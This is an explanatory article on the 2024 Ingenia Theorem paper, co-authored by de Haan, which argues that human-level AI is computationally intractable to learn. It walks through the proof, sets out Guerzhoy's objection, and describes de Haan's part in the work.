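### From explaining a mind to building one

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), which de Haan wrote with van Rooij, Guest, Rich and two other researchers, applies this kind of argument to AI. In its thought experiment, an engineer called Dr. Ingenia can repeatedly draw error-free examples of what people do in different situations, and has to use them to find a program that behaves approximately as people do.

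Dr. Conjectura and Dr. Ingenia both start from behaviour and look for an algorithm, but a proof that explaining a mind is hard does not show that building one is. Dr. Conjectura needs a description that fits the data and that other scientists can read. Dr. Ingenia's program can be as unintelligible as a large neural network, and only has to match human behaviour somewhat better than chance. Engineers could therefore conceivably build a mind that no scientist could explain. The argument that building a mind is also infeasible needed a separate proof about the engineer's problem, the Ingenia Theorem.

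## The 2024 proof about human-level AI and the objection to it

Van Rooij, Olivia Guest, Federico Adolfi, de Haan, Antonina Kolokolova and Rich published their paper in *Computational Brain & Behavior* in September 2024. They wanted to refute the claim that machine learning will inevitably and soon produce human-level AI. They also wanted cognitive scientists to use AI to work out theories rather than build copies of minds. The refutation depends on the Ingenia Theorem, which states that Dr. Ingenia's task is intractable.

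### The engineer's task

Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning. Each situation s is a string of n bits, and each behaviour is a string of m bits. A distribution D describes which situations occur and what people do in them, and Dr. Ingenia can draw examples from it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that a person might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given size K, such that for a situation s drawn from D

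Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The learning method only has to find such a program with probability δ(n) or more.

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a random guess is right. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show ten of them in a given situation, that chance is 1%. The functions ε and δ must be non-negligible, meaning that they stay above 1/nᵈ for large n, for some constant d. If n = 100 and both functions equal 1/n, the method may fail 99 times out of 100, and when it succeeds, its program only has to be right 2% of the time.

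The other conditions also favour Dr. Ingenia. Besides having error-free data, Dr. Ingenia is guaranteed that some program meets the standard. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and may look for a neural network or almost any other type of program. Real developers work with messy data from the internet. De Haan and his co-authors therefore argue that if the idealised task is intractable, the real one must be at least as hard.

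### The proof

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a source of random pairs (x, y), in which x has n bits and y has one, together with a size limit k. One of two things is guaranteed to be true:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program of size at most k always predicts y correctly from x.
- **Chance:** every program of size at most k, however slow, is right with probability at most 1/2 + 1/2ᵗ, where t = n¹⁻ᶜ and c is a constant between 0 and 1.

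Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that deciding which of the two cases holds is NP-hard, although they look very different.

Now suppose that somebody had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, and set K = k.
2. Run the learning method many times, which produces many programs.
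3. Test each program on fresh pairs and keep the most accurate one.
4. Answer "perfect" if it does clearly better than chance, and "chance" if it does not.

In the perfect case, a good program exists, so each run has a reasonable probability of finding a program that beats chance. In the chance case, no program within the size limit can do well on the test, whatever the method returns.

With n = 100, c = 1/2 and a margin of 1/n, a successful run in the perfect case gives a program that is right at least 51% of the time. In the chance case, t is 10, so no program is right more than about 50.1% of the time. About 100,000 fresh pairs are enough to tell two such programs apart. If only one run in 100 succeeds, the probability that 500 runs all fail is below 1%. Testing 500 programs makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, but using about 300,000 pairs per program makes this very unlikely.

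These numbers grow only polynomially with n, so the whole procedure would be fast. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist. Both this procedure and Hirahara's reduction use randomness, so the result depends on the standard assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

### Guerzhoy's objection

The learning method in the proof receives pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, but the proof does not show that these pairs resemble human behaviour. Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto makes this his central objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). A version of the critique appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior* in 2026.

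Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the task with D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof D can be any distribution that a program can sample in polynomial time. Guerzhoy points out that the paper's appendix requires the learning method to work "regardless of the distribution". Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that learns from human behaviour, even if it fails on everything else, and the theorem does not rule out such a method.

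To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy applies the same argument to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the situations are photographs and the behaviours are labels, the proof would show that no program can feasibly learn to label ImageNet, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012. Even if the engineers were lucky with an intractable problem, the argument would also apply to telling dark images from bright ones by their average brightness, which is certainly easy to learn.

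Guerzhoy uses SAT as a comparison. The general problem is NP-complete, but it is easy for formulas whose conditions each contain at most two variables. Similarly, a proof that some distributions are hard to learn does not show whether human behaviour is one of them.

The closest thing to a reply is a point van Rooij made on X in August 2023, more than a year before the critique. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij stressed that the proof covers only distributions that can be sampled efficiently. This makes the theorem more relevant to people, because human behaviour belongs to this class if brains are efficient computers. But the class also includes easy distributions, such as random letters or images labelled by brightness, so belonging to it does not make a distribution hard.

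A better defence would be to find something unlearnable in human behaviour itself. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, and no known method can predict the outputs of some algorithms, such as cryptographic hash functions, from examples. Guerzhoy replies that it is far from obvious that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they write down their intermediate steps and the data include these, learning may become easier, and it may become easy if the data include computer code for the algorithms.

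The paper's low standard for success makes this defence even harder. Calculations of this kind are a tiny part of what people do, so a program that got all of them wrong and everything else right would still beat chance by a wide margin. To defend the theorem, someone would have to show that almost all human behaviour is unlearnable.

That is hard to believe, at least for written conversation. There are about 10²⁴ strings of ten characters, or 80 bits. Even if a million of them were natural replies to a given question, a random string would be one of them less than once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A chatbot that gave a natural reply to one question in a hundred would do far better. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless write that existing AI systems fail to meet their low standard. They add that these systems are wrong in exponentially many situations, but this is compatible with high accuracy. With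 n = 100, a program that is right 99% of the time can be wrong in more than 10²⁸ situations.

Success on short conversations does not strictly contradict the theorem, because the theorem is about what happens as n grows, which no test at one size can settle. But it does undermine the claim that today's systems fail in the way the theorem predicts. Guerzhoy's objection succeeds because de Haan and his co-authors proved that a general learning problem is intractable, but did not prove that learning human behaviour is intractable.

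### The role of the size limit

A separate difficulty is that the hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance depends on K, the limit on the program's size. Van Rooij and colleagues compare K to the computer memory available to Dr. Ingenia and note that an engineer can buy more, which makes the limit sound like a practical detail.

In the hard inputs that Hirahara constructs, the perfect program checks whether the number of ones at certain positions in x is odd or even. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, quickly finds a rule of this type that fits the data. Hirahara explains that the hard part is deciding whether the rule can be compressed into a program of the permitted size.

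A list of the relevant positions takes only n bits, one for each position in x. An engineer allowed a program slightly longer than the description of a single situation could therefore learn these data easily. Developers of real AI systems can use far longer programs and do not need the shortest one that works, so the inputs on which the proof relies would be easy for them.

Learning arbitrary efficient functions probably remains hard even without a tight size limit, but the evidence comes from cryptography, since good encryption is supposed to produce data that no efficient program can learn to predict. Hirahara explains that the usual kinds of reduction cannot prove this more general problem NP-hard unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. A version of the Ingenia Theorem for engineers with plenty of memory would therefore need different assumptions, and Guerzhoy's objection would still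 apply to it.

### What the theorem still shows

The theorem does show that no fast learning method works for every efficiently sampled source of data, even if a good program of the required size exists and the method only has to do slightly better than chance. Guerzhoy (2026) describes the result similarly in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. The earlier critique says it is well known that some efficient functions are unlearnable, and traces this to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work.

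The result is still useful against one argument for human-level AI. Some programs are infeasible to learn from their behaviour. So even if the mind is a computer program and people produce unlimited examples of its behaviour, it does not follow that a good enough learning method can reproduce it. Anyone who expects machine learning to succeed needs to say something about the structure of human behaviour and why a particular method can exploit it.

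One such explanation comes from image recognition, where researchers believe that convolutional neural networks learn well from photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images. Guerzhoy calls such built-in tendencies inductive biases, and notes that nobody has proved that suitable ones for human-level AI cannot exist. Their existence is also unproven, and Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable.

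Van Rooij and colleagues go further and argue that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable must have a fast procedure that provably finds it. This reads "inevitable" too strictly. People who make such predictions usually extrapolate from past progress. They may well be overconfident, but their prediction concerns one system of a certain size, so they do not need a method that works for every n.

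Guerzhoy's argument from evolution is less convincing than the original objection. He argues that if a physical process on Earth produced beings with human language, and producing such beings is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. But evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour, so it did not solve Dr. Ingenia's problem. Intractability also does not imply that success in a single case was exponentially unlikely.

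The paper's advice to cognitive scientists can hold without the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues reject what they call makeism, the view that researchers can build cognition in a computer and that doing so is enough to explain it. They point out that many different algorithms sort a list correctly, so the sorted list does not show which one was used. Similarly, an AI system that behaved exactly like a person might work differently inside. This is a good reason not to treat such a system as an explanation of the mind, whether or not anyone can build it.

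### The forecast and AI in 2026

Van Rooij and colleagues also forecast that any AI system created "within the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent capacity of it. The theorem could not support this timescale even if it applied to human behaviour. It shows that no polynomial-time method exists, but not the size at which the problem becomes infeasible to solve, or how complex human situations are by that measure.

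The forecast still has decades to run, but AI has advanced a great deal since September 2024. By December 2026, AI agents could often complete a day's work for a skilled programmer, and researchers had used AI to settle famous mathematical problems that had been open for generations. These results are about performing tasks well, while the 2024 theorem is about matching human behaviour, which includes making human mistakes. A program that proves something no mathematician could prove is behaving less like a person.

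The 2026 results therefore do not show that anyone has solved AI-by-Learning. But Van Rooij and colleagues also make claims about performance. They argue that it is a mistake to assume AI systems will simply keep improving until they reach human level, because "the performance cannot scale up". Since then, performance has improved very quickly on the kind of difficult problems that one would expect to expose such a limit. This does not prove that the improvement will continue, but it counts against the claim that the theorem explains where it must stop.

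The authors extend their conclusion to separate capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, arguing that each is as general as the whole mind because it has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that engineers can't feasibly build a mind piece by piece, because that would be a feasible way of copying the whole, which the theorem supposedly excludes. Both arguments assume that the theorem applies to human behaviour, so they fail for the same reason as the original claim.

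Whether today's systems behave like people is a separate empirical question. Van Rooij and colleagues cite studies in which apparent similarities between AI and people disappeared under stricter testing, and they predict that this will keep happening. They add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. That makes the prediction hard to refute, because whenever a system passes a test, they can say the test was too easy.

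Some researchers now have trouble telling whether their participants are human. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026) cited patterns in response times as grounds for suspecting that bots were among the participants in one of its online datasets. A critic then showed that these patterns could not establish whether bots were present. It remains unclear whether any bots took part, so the episode provides little evidence about how well AI imitates people, but it shows that some obvious statistical tests are inadequate.

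### De Haan's part in the paper

De Haan is the fourth of six authors, and van Rooij is the corresponding author. Readers cannot tell from the order of names who did what. De Haan probably worked on the proof, which is close to his specialism, but Kolokolova, a computer scientist at Memorial University of Newfoundland, may have worked on it too. As a co-author, he shares responsibility for the paper's claims, including the forecast. Attributing particular sentences to him would be a guess, as would assuming that he holds every view van Rooij and Guest have expressed elsewhere.

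Van Rooij and Guest have spoken for the paper in public, and the press release about it quotes them but not de Haan. He also had no part in their 2026 article in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, which restates some of the paper's arguments. In it they argue that success at tasks is not the same as having a mental capacity, and that AI systems cannot scale. Radboud University's news item about the article includes their comparison of AI models to tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anyone understood what causes the tides.

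De Haan has made no known public statement of his own about the risks of AI. The 2024 paper is about whether human-level AI is feasible and what AI can contribute to cognitive science. Van Rooij and colleagues mention some social harms, such as the poor treatment of the workers AI systems depend on, but they do not discuss human extinction. Readers also cannot infer de Haan's view of that risk from the theorem, because an AI system could be dangerous without behaving like a person.
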